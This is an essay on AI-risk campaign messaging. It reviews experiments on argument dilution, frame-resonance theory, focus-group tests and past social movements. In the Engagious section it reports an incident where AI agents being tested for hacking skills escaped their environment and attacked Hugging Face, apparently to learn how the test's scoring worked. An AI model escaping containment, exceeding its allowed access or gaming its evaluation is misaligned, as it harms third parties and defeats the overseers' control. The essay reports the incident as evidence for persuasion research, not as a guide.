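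### Weak but relevant arguments

Campaigners rarely add irrelevant facts on purpose. They are more likely to add a true and relevant reason that is weaker than their best one. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies of similar choices involving products, penalties and scholarships. In each of the first four, some participants chose between a strong offer alone and the same offer with a weaker extra, while others saw only one version and judged it.

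| Offer and weaker extra | Judgement without the extra | Judgement with it | Choosers who included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPod Touch, one free song (price people would pay) | $242 | $177 | 92% |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, three-star restaurant (price per night) | $109 | $92 | 72% |
| $750 littering fine, two hours of community service (severity, 1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.22 | 86% |
| $1,750 scholarship, $15 for books (generosity, 1 to 7) | 4.29 | 3.34 | 64% |

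The littering result is the most relevant to warnings because it concerns something unpleasant. People who saw the combined penalty rated it as milder, even though the added community service should make it worse for anyone who would rather not do it.

The remaining three studies examined how people were thinking. Weaver and colleagues expected participants to treat the parts of an offer separately and add them if they had to memorise each one, but to average them if they had to form a general impression. The results supported this. Choosers also became better at predicting what others would think when the researchers prompted them to consider the big picture.

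However, a hotel is a single business, so a mediocre restaurant may make a guest wonder about the rooms. Arguments can be more independent, as whether smoking makes a car smell has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) therefore tested lists of arguments, three of them from real public campaigns, in *“Top 10” reasons*.

In one study, 34 smokers read either ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or only the two strongest. Those who read two reasons were more inclined to quit (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). In a study of 107 students, those who read three reasons to vote were more likely to say they would vote than those who read ten (6.25 against 5.54). People who saw only the top reason to attend the University of Michigan found it more convincing than a list of ten that ended with "You will never run out of coffee houses"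 (4.48 against 4.01).

The remaining study, of 54 students who wanted to be fit, found dilution only among people who enjoy thinking hard. They rated their likelihood of exercising at 4.99 after reading three reasons to exercise and at 3.66 after reading ten. People who enjoy thinking hard less showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Averaging may not fully explain the result for smokers. When a wider sample of about 140 people rated the seriousness of each reason separately, the two strongest averaged 6.61 and the other eight averaged 5.79, for an overall average of 5.95. But the smokers who read the whole list rated the overall severity of smoking's consequences at 4.80, below the average for even the weaker reasons. Smokers may take each reason less seriously than other people do, and because there were only 34 of them, chance may have exaggerated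 the drop.

The evidence from drug adverts is stronger. American adverts for prescription drugs have to mention side effects, so they often list strokes or suicidal thoughts alongside headaches. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the rest heard a version without the three seconds that named three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version judged the side effects to be less severe overall.

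People who heard the full version recalled more of the serious side effects (3.18 on average against 2.78), so they hadn't simply stopped listening. Likewise, a listener could remember an AI campaigner's extinction warning and still take it less seriously because of the other harms mentioned with it.

Print adverts for other drugs gave similar results. Across the experiments, adding minor side effects lowered severity ratings by 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366), which is a small effect. In the experiment with an advert for Abilify, where the effect was somewhat larger, the ratings were 5.33 with the minor side effects and 5.74 without them. In at least three of the experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug, so changing how severe a danger seems may not change what people do about it.

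Sivanathan and Kakkar also found that the dilution disappeared when they printed the serious side effects in larger, bold red type. People who saw the full list then judged the drug as severely as people who saw only the serious ones. In the formula, emphasis gives an argument more weight. If the clerk gives job loss a weight of 2 and extinction a weight of 1, the leaflet with both brings her to (0 + 16 + 2) / 4 = 4.5, instead of 3.33.

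Similarly, Schulz's conference poster *Does less persuade more?* reports an experiment with 279 people in which four weak arguments reduced the effect of a strong one, but not when the instructions and layout directed readers to the strongest argument. A campaigner who wants to mention several AI harms could therefore put one in the headline and the others in smaller type, but would still have to work out which one readers find strongest.

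### How weak is too weak?

Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tried to find out when additional arguments stop helping a message and start diluting it. In four German-language experiments, a politician or a company spokesman argued for a proposal with either one strong argument or the same argument after three or four weaker ones. Readers then rated the proposal from 1 to 5. Other ratings, on the same scale, measured how strong each weaker argument seemed.

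| Proposal | Strength of the lesser arguments | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.13 to 3.33 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway line | 2.49 to 3.20 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.13 to 2.43 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check, weak extras | 1.45 to 1.82 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health check, moderate extras | 3.16 to 3.47 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

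Adding the lesser arguments helped when all of them scored above the middle of the scale, and hurt when most or all scored below it. One weak argument for the health check was that it came with a free video about lowering cholesterol. A moderate one was that it would save the health system money, which is a reasonable goal but wouldn't persuade many young people to go to a clinic.

Obermaier and Koch conclude that people add arguments of moderate strength and average weak ones. But readers may have been averaging throughout, since averaging can produce both results, as when an argument worth 5 raised the clerk's judgement and one worth 2 lowered it. The experiments can't settle this, because the ratings of argument strength and of the proposal use different scales, so a 3.4 on one needn't equal a 3.4 on the other.

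The cultural centre result surprised the researchers, who explained it only afterwards. They then used that explanation to predict both health-check results correctly, which makes it more credible. But each experiment had only 118 to 172 readers, and the strong argument always came last. The researchers also chose subjects that few readers had thought about before, whereas far more people already have an opinion about AI.

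### When more arguments persuade more

Some older experiments found that giving people more arguments persuaded them more. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the speaker's likability, but not significantly by the number of arguments.

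In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments in a proposal for a university to introduce a comprehensive exam. They told some of the university's students that the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years. According to Weaver and colleagues (2014), one strong argument was that the exam would earn the university the highest rating from an accrediting board, while one specious argument compared requiring the exam only of graduate students to racial discrimination.

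Students whom the exam might affect found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine specious ones, while students who would have left long before then found the opposite. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), adds that for the first group, more strong arguments increased persuasion and more weak ones reduced it.

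The averaging formula fits the first half of that result. With the clerk's starting values, three arguments worth 8 bring a reader to 6 and nine bring her to 7.2, because her earlier view counts for less as arguments are added. But by the same formula, nine arguments worth 2 should also do better than three, at 1.8 against 1.5. A longer list of bad arguments does worse only if their strength is below zero, meaning that they count against the proposal. A comparison to racial discrimination could do that by making readers distrust the writer.

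Mentioning extinction may have this effect on listeners who find the idea absurd rather than unlikely. If the clerk scored the extinction argument at −4 instead of 2, adding it to the job loss argument would reduce her support for the testing law from 4 to 1.33. She might decide that someone who believes AI could cause extinction must also be wrong about her job.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* explains why the stakes matter. People who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments, which the model calls the central route. Others take a peripheral route and rely on simple cues, which can include the number of arguments. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a rule that people may learn from experience, that length implies strength.

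A poster listing ten AI harms might therefore impress someone who walks past without reading them, though Chaiken's result suggests that a campaigner shouldn't rely on this. Anyone who plans to phone a senator or draft a bill will probably read more carefully. Those readers have more use for good arguments and are more likely to notice bad ones.

### Why writers prefer the longer draft

Writers find it hard to notice dilution because they compare drafts, while their readers see only the finished text. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found in four studies that people averaged the values of the items in a package when they judged it alone, but added them when they compared two packages. In one study, law professors evaluated candidates for a law faculty. Adding articles in middling journals to an article in a better journal lowered their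 opinion of a candidate they judged alone, but raised it when they compared two candidates side by side.

Someone who reads a single leaflet has nothing to compare it with, so she forms an impression of the whole. If she has two leaflets that are identical except that one adds a line about misinformation, she can ignore what they share and consider only whether the extra line is better than nothing. She will usually decide that it is, unless the line is silly. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014) likewise suggest in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* that comparison draws attention to the extra item.

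But Krüger and colleagues dispute the other half of the finding. In their three experiments, people who saw only one package were largely indifferent to the extra item, so they showed little sign of dilution. They also point out that the choosers in the original research always compared two versions, while the judges always saw one. Much of presenters' apparent blind spot came from comparing two versions, and it appeared in anyone who did so.

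Both groups of researchers give campaigners the same reason to distrust their own preference for the longer draft: people who can see what was added tend to approve it, whether they are a committee reviewing a leaflet with the latest additions marked or a focus group given both versions. In the smoking study, 88% of a separate group of 34 people recommended the ten-reason list, which had done worse with smokers. A fairer test would be to show each person only one version and compare the groups' responses.

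Some of the original effects were also smaller in larger samples. The marketing firm ConversionXL repeated the iPod study with 596 people in *Testing Presenter's Paradox*. Adding the free song lowered the price people would pay by $11, compared with $65 in the original, and the $11 difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17). The firm also tested six other products. Most results leaned weakly towards dilution, but people valued a camera at about $50 more when it came with a spare battery, perhaps because the advert showed the battery.

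The firm's version of the smoking study had nearly 600 readers and gave a mixed result. People who read three reasons rated the consequences as more serious than people who read ten did (6.59 against 6.37), but those who read ten rated smoking as riskier (6.46 against 6.06). The second comparison may contain an error, because the firm reported a P value of 0.03, and a gap that wide between groups that large should have a much smaller one. The study did not go through peer review, but it suggests that any real effect is smaller than the first studies implied.

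### From drug adverts to AI leaflets

None of these experiments used a message about AI. The drug advert studies are the nearest comparison, because the adverts also list the harms of one product. Those studies had large samples and consistent results. But the minor harms in the adverts were side effects such as headaches and dry mouth. The equivalent in an AI leaflet would be listing ugly computer-generated pictures as a harm alongside extinction. Job loss does well in message tests, so many readers will presumably find it at least moderately convincing, and Obermaier and Koch found that arguments of moderate strength helped.

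The serious side effects in a drug advert are also easy to believe, because the company admits to them. Extinction is the gravest harm in an AI leaflet, but many readers find it the hardest to believe. Which harm dilutes the other may therefore depend on what readers are asked. If a reader who accepts every claim is asked how severe AI's harms are overall, she may average extinction with job loss and give a lower answer than she would for extinction alone. If a sceptic is asked how convincing the leaflet is, he may rate it lower because it mentions extinction.

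Averaging is also a natural way to answer some of the questions in these experiments, such as how severe a drug's side effects are overall. But a voter needs only one sufficient reason to sign a petition, and if she finds it in the paragraph on jobs, she can ignore the rest. The studies of voting and quitting smoking are closer to the petition case because they measured what people intended to do, but they were among the smallest.

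The effect of adding a weak argument should also depend on how firmly people hold their existing opinions. Suppose the clerk gives her earlier lack of support for the law a weight of 4 instead of 1. A leaflet about jobs then brings her only to 8 / 5 = 1.6, and adding the extinction claim worth 2 raises her slightly, to 10 / 6 = 1.67. By the averaging rule, a weak argument is less likely to put off someone whom the strong one has hardly moved than someone who is close to agreeing.

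Most campaigns also have a mixed audience. Suppose half are clerks who score job loss at 8 and extinction at 2, the other half give the reverse scores, and every weight is back at 1. A leaflet with both harms brings everyone to 3.33. A leaflet about jobs alone brings the clerks to 4 and the others to 1, an average of 2.5. The umbrella message produces more support on average, even though each person would have responded better to a message about only the harm they fear most.

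Whether that average is useful depends on how much support people need before they act. If they sign a petition at 3 or above, everyone who gets the umbrella message signs, compared with half of those who get the jobs leaflet. Raising the threshold to 3.5 leaves the jobs leaflet's result unchanged, but nobody who gets the umbrella message signs. An opinion poll could show the umbrella message ahead in both cases. A campaigner who can tell the two halves of the audience apart would do best to send each its own leaflet, which would bring everyone to 4.

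In these sums, each argument keeps the same strength whatever appears beside it. That assumption is reasonable for lung cancer and a smelly car, but perhaps not for AI. Someone who learns that a company sold a biased hiring program without checking it may more readily believe that the company would release something far more dangerous. Suppose she scores the bias argument at 5 and the extinction argument, on its own, at 2. Together they would bring her to 2.33, but if the bias story raised her extinction score to 5, they would bring her to 3.33.

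## Do present harms make an extinction warning more believable?

The story about biased hiring software may make the clerk more willing to believe in extinction risk, or it may make her feel that the campaigner has gone from a fair complaint to a far-fetched one. Sociologists have a theory about what makes such a message convincing, and the message-testing firm Engagious tried a version of it on conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026. Neither the theory nor the test establishes which reaction is more common.

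### Six conditions for resonance

In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford proposed conditions for frame resonance, and they later grouped six of them under a frame's credibility and its relevance. Credibility depends on the frame's fit with evidence, its consistency and the standing of the speaker. Relevance depends on the frame's importance to listeners and its fit with their experience and with familiar stories. Benford and Snow state most of these as hypotheses.

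A frame fits the evidence if listeners can see something in the world that looks like a sign of what the speaker claims, even if the claim is false. Benford and Snow give the example of Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft behind a comet would take them to heaven. Benford and Snow also suggest that a frame becomes more credible and appeals to more people as its supporters find more evidence.

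AI has never caused an extinction, so a campaigner who warns only of that has few examples to give. Present harms provide many, but some of them, such as a data centre raising a town's electricity bills, don't support the extinction argument. That argument depends on AI being capable and on its makers being unable to fully control it. Lost jobs suggest the first, and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager suggests the second.

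The same distinction applies in probability theory. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI could escape human control. If she thinks layoffs are equally likely whether or not AI could escape, hearing about them should leave her estimate at 10%. If she thinks some other event is three times as likely if AI could escape than if it couldn't, hearing about it should triple her odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. Few people calculate like this, but the example shows how a true and upsetting story can leave the extinction claim as doubtful as before.

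Everyday experience can also count against a message. Benford and Snow cite research on Czech women under communism, whose government made them take paid jobs while they still ran their homes. The exhaustion led many to reject the goal of women's equality. An office worker who spends her day correcting a chatbot's mistakes may likewise dismiss the idea that it could overpower humanity. A campaigner who opens with biased decisions and false answers reminds her of AI's failures just before warning that it will become dangerously capable.

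Job loss avoids this problem because AI has to be competent to take someone's job. Job loss is also easy to believe. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, including majorities in both parties.

Consistency means that a group's claims agree with each other and with its conduct. Benford and Snow mention Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group that professed nonviolence but hurt its chances of wider support by using tactics that broke with nonviolent tradition. An umbrella message contains more claims that could conflict than a warning about extinction alone. If the group behind it has never shown any interest in jobs, listeners may suspect opportunism when it warns about job loss.

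Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who promotes AI through his company DeepLearning.AI, voices that suspicion in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Ng has a commercial interest in AI's reputation, but his complaint would worry an honest campaigner too, because people reading a leaflet about job loss might not be able to tell whether the group behind it cares about jobs or chose the subject because it tested well.

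Whether people believe a warning also depends on who gives it. Benford found that nuclear disarmament groups recruited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at their rallies. The heads of AI companies have similar inside knowledge, but Carroll and Ellsberg had left the establishment they criticised, while Sam Altman still sells AI. Listeners may wonder why he doesn't stop, or whether his warnings are a way to advertise how powerful it is.

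Listeners may trust an unknown speaker about something they can't check if he accurately describes present harms they have seen for themselves. He could lose that trust by getting those harms wrong. For example, the Blue Rose Research script predicted the loss of 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that this figure has "no credible empirical basis" and dismisses superintelligence as a science-fiction hypothetical. Populist scripts of this type did move voters, so the figure probably didn't bother most viewers. But a senator's aide who checked it would have a reason to doubt everything after it.

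An extinction warning resembles a story people know from fiction, in which machines turn on their makers. Present harms could link the warning to familiar real cases in which a company rushed a product to market and others suffered for it.

The remaining condition is that the listener must care about the issue. Survival presumably matters to everyone, yet in the poll by The Argument far more voters thought extinction likely than ranked AI among their top two issues. Jobs and children get people's attention more easily. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such worries may be the "gateway" to concern about extinction risk, because job loss and mass surveillance are related to the fear that people will gradually lose their influence to AI. But a listener who is worried about her job may hear the whole message and still care only about her job. The article adds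 that AI safety campaigners have long worried that everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation altogether.

### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious began with much the same gateway idea. Its researchers expected that they would first have to address people's current worries about AI, then use the credibility this earned them to introduce catastrophic risks, and finally turn to regulation. They tested scripts on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The participants in such a test turn a dial while they listen, so that researchers can see which passages they like. After both rounds, Engagious recommended this order:

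1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people who cause a catastrophe with AI, people who use it to control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Remedies: among others, government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

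The July script had no such second step. It relied on the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain what conservatives disliked about the warnings. Conservatives may have doubted the speakers more than the danger, since YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found 44% of them concerned about that outcome in 2026.

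Some campaigners already use other messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction risk, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. That figure indicates how many people such a presenter can reach, but not whether viewers believed him.

For the August script, Engagious replaced the three company heads with an account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment when they escaped. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

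Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that learning about it had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. This fits the condition about evidence because the incident, unlike job losses, was a case of AI systems escaping control. The incident was still far from extinction, since the agents attacked a company's computers and killed nobody.

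Campaigners could easily weaken this evidence by retelling it carelessly. *The Impact*, an MF Strategies newsletter, summarised a *Fortune* report and told readers that the models had gone rogue to steal the test's answers. METR thought this was not the main reason for what they did. The difference hardly affects the lesson about control, but an opponent can easily and publicly correct a campaigner who gets the reason wrong.

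The August participants also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious had written in the script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have prompted the comparisons. Its researchers think the films gave people a familiar reference point. At least the warning's resemblance to fiction didn't stop participants from taking it seriously once they also had a real case to consider.

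The tests also offer some support for the condition about experience. In July, the claim that AI makes people dumber didn't move participants much, because those who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. But participants readily believed that it could harm children's education. Engagious changed the line to "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, perhaps because that claim is harder to check against personal experience.

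People who took the danger seriously still had doubts about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### Why the tests can't identify the cause

The Hugging Face story may explain the change, as Engagious says, but Engagious also removed the company heads from the message, replaced the line about dumber people and admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. For example, conservatives might have responded better in August simply because nobody was asking them to trust Altman.

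Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and publishes no dial scores. Focus groups usually have around ten members, so the totals were probably small. If each round had 40 people and half of the July participants found the warning plausible, the August share would have to be about 30 points higher for researchers to have a good chance of distinguishing the change from luck. Engagious also doesn't describe assigning people to the two scripts at random, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start, or two or three more weeks of news about AI may have changed their minds.

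Both scripts seem to have opened with present harms, so no group heard the catastrophic warning alone. This is a bigger gap in the evidence for anyone deciding whether to mention those harms.

| | No account of Hugging Face | With an account of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | July: fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives | August: more plausible to both |
| No present harms | Not tested | Not tested |

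The July result suggests that present harms were not enough to make catastrophe believable to conservatives, though conservatives might have been even more dismissive without them. The Hugging Face story might also have worked just as well if it had opened the script. To find out, Engagious would have had to fill in the bottom row.

### How present harms could backfire

The July groups are also the best available evidence that present harms could make an extinction warning less believable. Participants heard about familiar problems first, and Engagious writes that warnings about future ones then struck them as fearmongering. Opening with ordinary problems might make extinction sound stranger by contrast, and a listener who reacts this way may start to doubt the ordinary problems too. But the July groups can't show that the opening caused the reaction, because an extinction warning alone might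 have sounded just as exaggerated.

A listener may also agree with the speaker while thinking of a milder danger. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, is by a volunteer who canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate. In about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, the volunteer had never seen an issue get such a response. About 90% of voters stayed for the full conversation about AI. In the discussion that followed, a reader doubted that the voters had understood. The reader argued that most people who dislike AI dislike what companies, governments and employers do with it, and that voters take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over those institutions.

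The reader compared the volunteer to UFO enthusiasts who learn that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The astronomers are worried that people keep believing in UFOs. Mentioning present harms could make this kind of misunderstanding more likely. If a campaigner has just spent two minutes on employers who replace their staff and companies that spy on their customers, his listeners have good reason to think that "we could lose control" refers to those employers and companies.

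Engagious may have had the same problem without noticing. Of the three future problems in its sequence, one involves AI acting by itself and two involve people using AI against other people. Its summary doesn't report reactions to each one separately. Since Americans worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI agents, some of those who found the "future problems" plausible in August may have been thinking of terrorists or dictators, even though they had been told about agents that escaped.

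Whether the misunderstanding matters depends on what the campaigner is asking for. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both support better telescopes. In the same way, someone who fears her employer's software and someone who fears runaway AI can both support independent tests. The commenter conceded that a demand to stop AI completely would be different, because stopping could cause a recession and so divide people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction.

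### The missing comparison

Searches up to October 2026 found no randomised trial that gave some people an extinction warning alone and others the same warning with information about present harms. An unpublished trial may exist, since campaigns often keep their message tests private.

A British trial comes fairly close to testing this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the March 2026 trial, in which the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. The low score gives campaigners a reason to lead with another harm, as the post's title advises, but it isn't evidence that people find extinction more believable when it comes second.

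People can also come to believe the extinction warning without hearing about present harms first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard event on extinction risk. That audience was not typical, though, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event.

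The difference between an extinction-only and a combined message may be small, so a trial would need many people to detect it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an early online test, found that people who read one of four essays about AI risk became more concerned than a control group, but the differences between the essays were not statistically significant. If 30% of those who read the extinction-only message found extinction plausible, and adding present harms raised that to 35%, researchers would need about 1,400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Filling all four cells of the table would take about 5,500.

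Researchers would also need to ask people to describe in their own words what they think AI might do. Otherwise they could count someone as persuaded of extinction risk when she has only become afraid of how her manager might use AI.

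## What happened when other movements widened their message?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons, American trade unionists and climate activists have all tried to reach more people by talking about more than their original subject. The evidence from the nuclear and labour campaigns is historical, so it can show how a wider message causes trouble but not how often. On climate change, researchers have run experiments in which only some people saw the wider message.

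### Quarrels among disarmament groups

In the early 1980s, American peace groups campaigned for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their arsenals. Benford studied the movement in Austin, Texas, and in 1993 published an analysis of its internal arguments. As Benford and Snow explain, he used "frame disputes" for disagreements about what was wrong and what to do about it, and "frame resonance disputes" for disagreements about how to present the problem so that the most people would act.

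An AI coalition could have both frame disputes and resonance disputes. It would be a frame dispute if an extinction campaigner and an ethics researcher disagreed about whether runaway AI or corporate power is the main danger. It would be a resonance dispute if two extinction campaigners agreed about the danger but argued over whether to put job loss on the leaflet. A message test could help the two campaigners decide. It would do little to settle the frame dispute, because learning which danger voters find more compelling gives the researcher no reason to change her mind about which is the main one.

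Widening the message can turn a dispute about how to appeal to people (a resonance dispute) into one about what the problem is (a frame dispute). A founder who accepted job loss as a way to recruit people may find that the recruits consider it the main danger. The evidence that widening a message contributes to quarrels over purity, efficiency and territory comes partly from Benford's 1993 analysis and partly from a study of a movement to reform Catholic worship. In Austin, frame disputes were common enough to affect how the movement organised itself and how its groups dealt with each other.

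AI groups would start further apart than the peace groups did, because they disagree about which harm to fear. But the Austin experience would apply only if they worked closely enough to interfere with each other. The Austin peace groups were appealing to the same residents, whereas a national group focused on extinction risk and one focused on bias could sign the same leaflet without sharing a budget, an office or members.

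According to Benford and Snow, the US movement against the death penalty split into abolitionists, who wanted to end executions altogether, and litigators, who tried to save their own clients one at a time, but each side still recognised that it needed the other. This was presumably easier because abolitionists also gain when a litigator saves a client. A court ruling against a biased hiring program would help a group working on extinction risk in the same way only if it gave outsiders a broader right to inspect AI systems.

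*Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* describes a varied movement that looked for a minimal consensus so that its members could protest together, and that consensus was inevitably moderate. The nuclear freeze fits that description, since people could support it whether they blamed the arms race on capitalism, the Soviet Union or a decline in morality.

But a freeze would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place, as The Texas Observer (1982) pointed out. David Edwards, a professor of government at the University of Texas, feared that after a partial victory people would say, "Well, we took care of that," and turn to something else. He wanted the movement to start discussing the next steps before it won a freeze.

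An AI testing law carries the same risk if the public would think it settled the matter and the tests would miss the systems that extinction campaigners fear most. Both conditions are plausible. But the risk comes from what a group demands, so it could arise with either a narrow message or an umbrella message.

The peace movement later widened its message. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* compares surveys of American peace organisations from 1988 and 1992 and finds that their emphasis moved from the freeze towards global interdependence. The movement shrank over the same period. The wider message was not necessarily the cause, since the Cold War also ended between the two surveys, which removed an obvious reason to join. The organisations may also have looked for new subjects because they were already losing people.

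### American labour and paper money

Babb's 1996 study covers the American labour movement from 1866 to 1886, when many of its members took up greenbackism. Greenbackers wanted the government to issue paper money that people could not exchange for gold, which they expected to make credit cheaper. The Union had used such money during the Civil War, and the country had returned to the gold standard by the end of the 1870s.

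American wage earners cared about currency because they still believed that every one of them had an excellent chance of becoming a small proprietor, according to an article written decades later in Popular Science Monthly. A man who expected to open his own workshop would need a loan, so cheap credit mattered to him, while a man who expected to spend his life in someone else's factory had more reason to care about his wages. The article added that trade unionism could easily turn into greenbackism for as long as workers expected to become proprietors.

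Benford and Snow cite Babb's work as support for the hypothesis that a frame mobilises people better when it fits their everyday experience. They also cite it when warning that supporters can destabilise a movement by widening its frame against their leaders' wishes. Evidence from the American workers' movement alone can't show how large either effect is. Several banking panics during the period Babb studied could also have unsettled the movement, whatever its message.

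A message about AI and jobs also depends on people's experience. Suppose an extinction group recruits clerks by predicting that AI will replace them within three years. If most of them still have their jobs by then, they may also stop believing the group about extinction. If the prediction comes true, clerks may blame the managers who dismissed them rather than the company that made the software, and want a campaign against employers. The group's message would then no longer match its supporters' experience, even though it was right about jobs.

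The instability Babb described also requires supporters who can influence the organisation. Union members can vote out their leaders or stop paying dues. People who sign an online petition for a non-profit with a few large donors can do neither, so its leaders could probably keep their original aim. An extinction group would be more exposed to this problem if it built a real membership, which it might well want to do to put pressure on senators.

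### New reasons for the same climate policy

Wider messages have also helped some campaigns. Benford and Snow mention research on disputes over waste incinerators, where residents could either object to having one near their homes or argue more generally for recycling. The researchers concluded that an early appeal to a wider public might have mattered more to the outcome than the community's wealth, how well organised it was or the size of the incinerator. The argument for recycling still supported the residents' original demand, and it offered another way to deal with the rubbish.

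A campaigner for an AI testing law who now talks only about loss of control could widen the appeal in several ways. He could switch to a different reason, such as biased hiring. He could give both reasons for the same law, which would be an umbrella message. Or he could keep his original reason and ask for wage insurance as well as testing. Climate researchers have mostly studied switching reasons and adding policies.

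In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) looked for reasons to act on climate change that might appeal even to people who doubt that humans are causing it. They surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country in 2050 after people had acted on climate change, and rated whether things such as the economy, disease and people's honesty would be better or worse than today. They also said how likely they were to take political action and to change their habits at home, and chose how much of a $150 prize they would donate to an environmental group if they won it.

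People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral community, were more willing to act. Among participants who accepted that humans were changing the climate, these expectations were about as closely linked to action as the belief that climate change was important. The links also held among the 908 doubters in the analysis, who came from 14 countries. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, had the weakest link to action overall.

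This was a survey, and nobody randomly assigned participants to hear about other benefits, so it does not show that an extinction campaigner could win over sceptics by talking about the other benefits of an AI law. People who already support environmental groups may expect good things from whatever those groups propose. Bain and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not establish what caused what.

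*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), by Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath, describes two experiments of the kind that the survey lacked. A total of 1,664 Americans read a text that justified climate policy by one kind of benefit: a lower risk from climate change, a stronger economy, a closer community or better health. The researchers then measured support for government policies and willingness to change personal behaviour and take part in environmental politics.

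The choice of reason had very weak average effects, which were not statistically significant and followed no consistent pattern. Some estimates were larger among people who did not consider climate change serious, but those were negative and could also be due to chance. The experiments could still have missed a modest benefit. If each text had about 200 readers, a difference would have had to be roughly 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

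Bernauer and McGrath thought their participants had already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more text could hardly change their minds. They expected stronger effects among people who knew little about the subject or had no firm opinion. So their result would apply to AI only if views on AI were about as settled as views on the climate. That seems doubtful, since most people in the August 2026 Engagious groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. But so many Americans already support independent safety standards that a new reason could not add much support.

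The policy also has to address the new concern that campaigners cite. Closing a coal plant reduces both carbon emissions and the soot that people breathe, so climate campaigners can honestly cite better health as a reason to close it. By that standard, biased hiring is a fair reason for an AI testing law, but job loss is a poor one, even if it does well in message tests.

Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as their main justification, because promoting other reasons would take money and public attention, with uncertain benefit. An extinction group could use the same argument for keeping its message narrow. But if the reason given hardly affects public support, the group loses little by choosing the one its allies prefer.

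Neither study tested an umbrella message. Bernauer and McGrath gave each person one justification and called for future experiments on combinations. Bain and colleagues mention earlier research that gives a reason for caution. It suggested that messages about the importance of climate change and messages about the other benefits of addressing it may counteract each other when American conservatives hear both. The same would happen with AI only if some listeners disliked the extinction warning enough to oppose a law they would otherwise have supported because of biased hiring.

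### New policies in the same package

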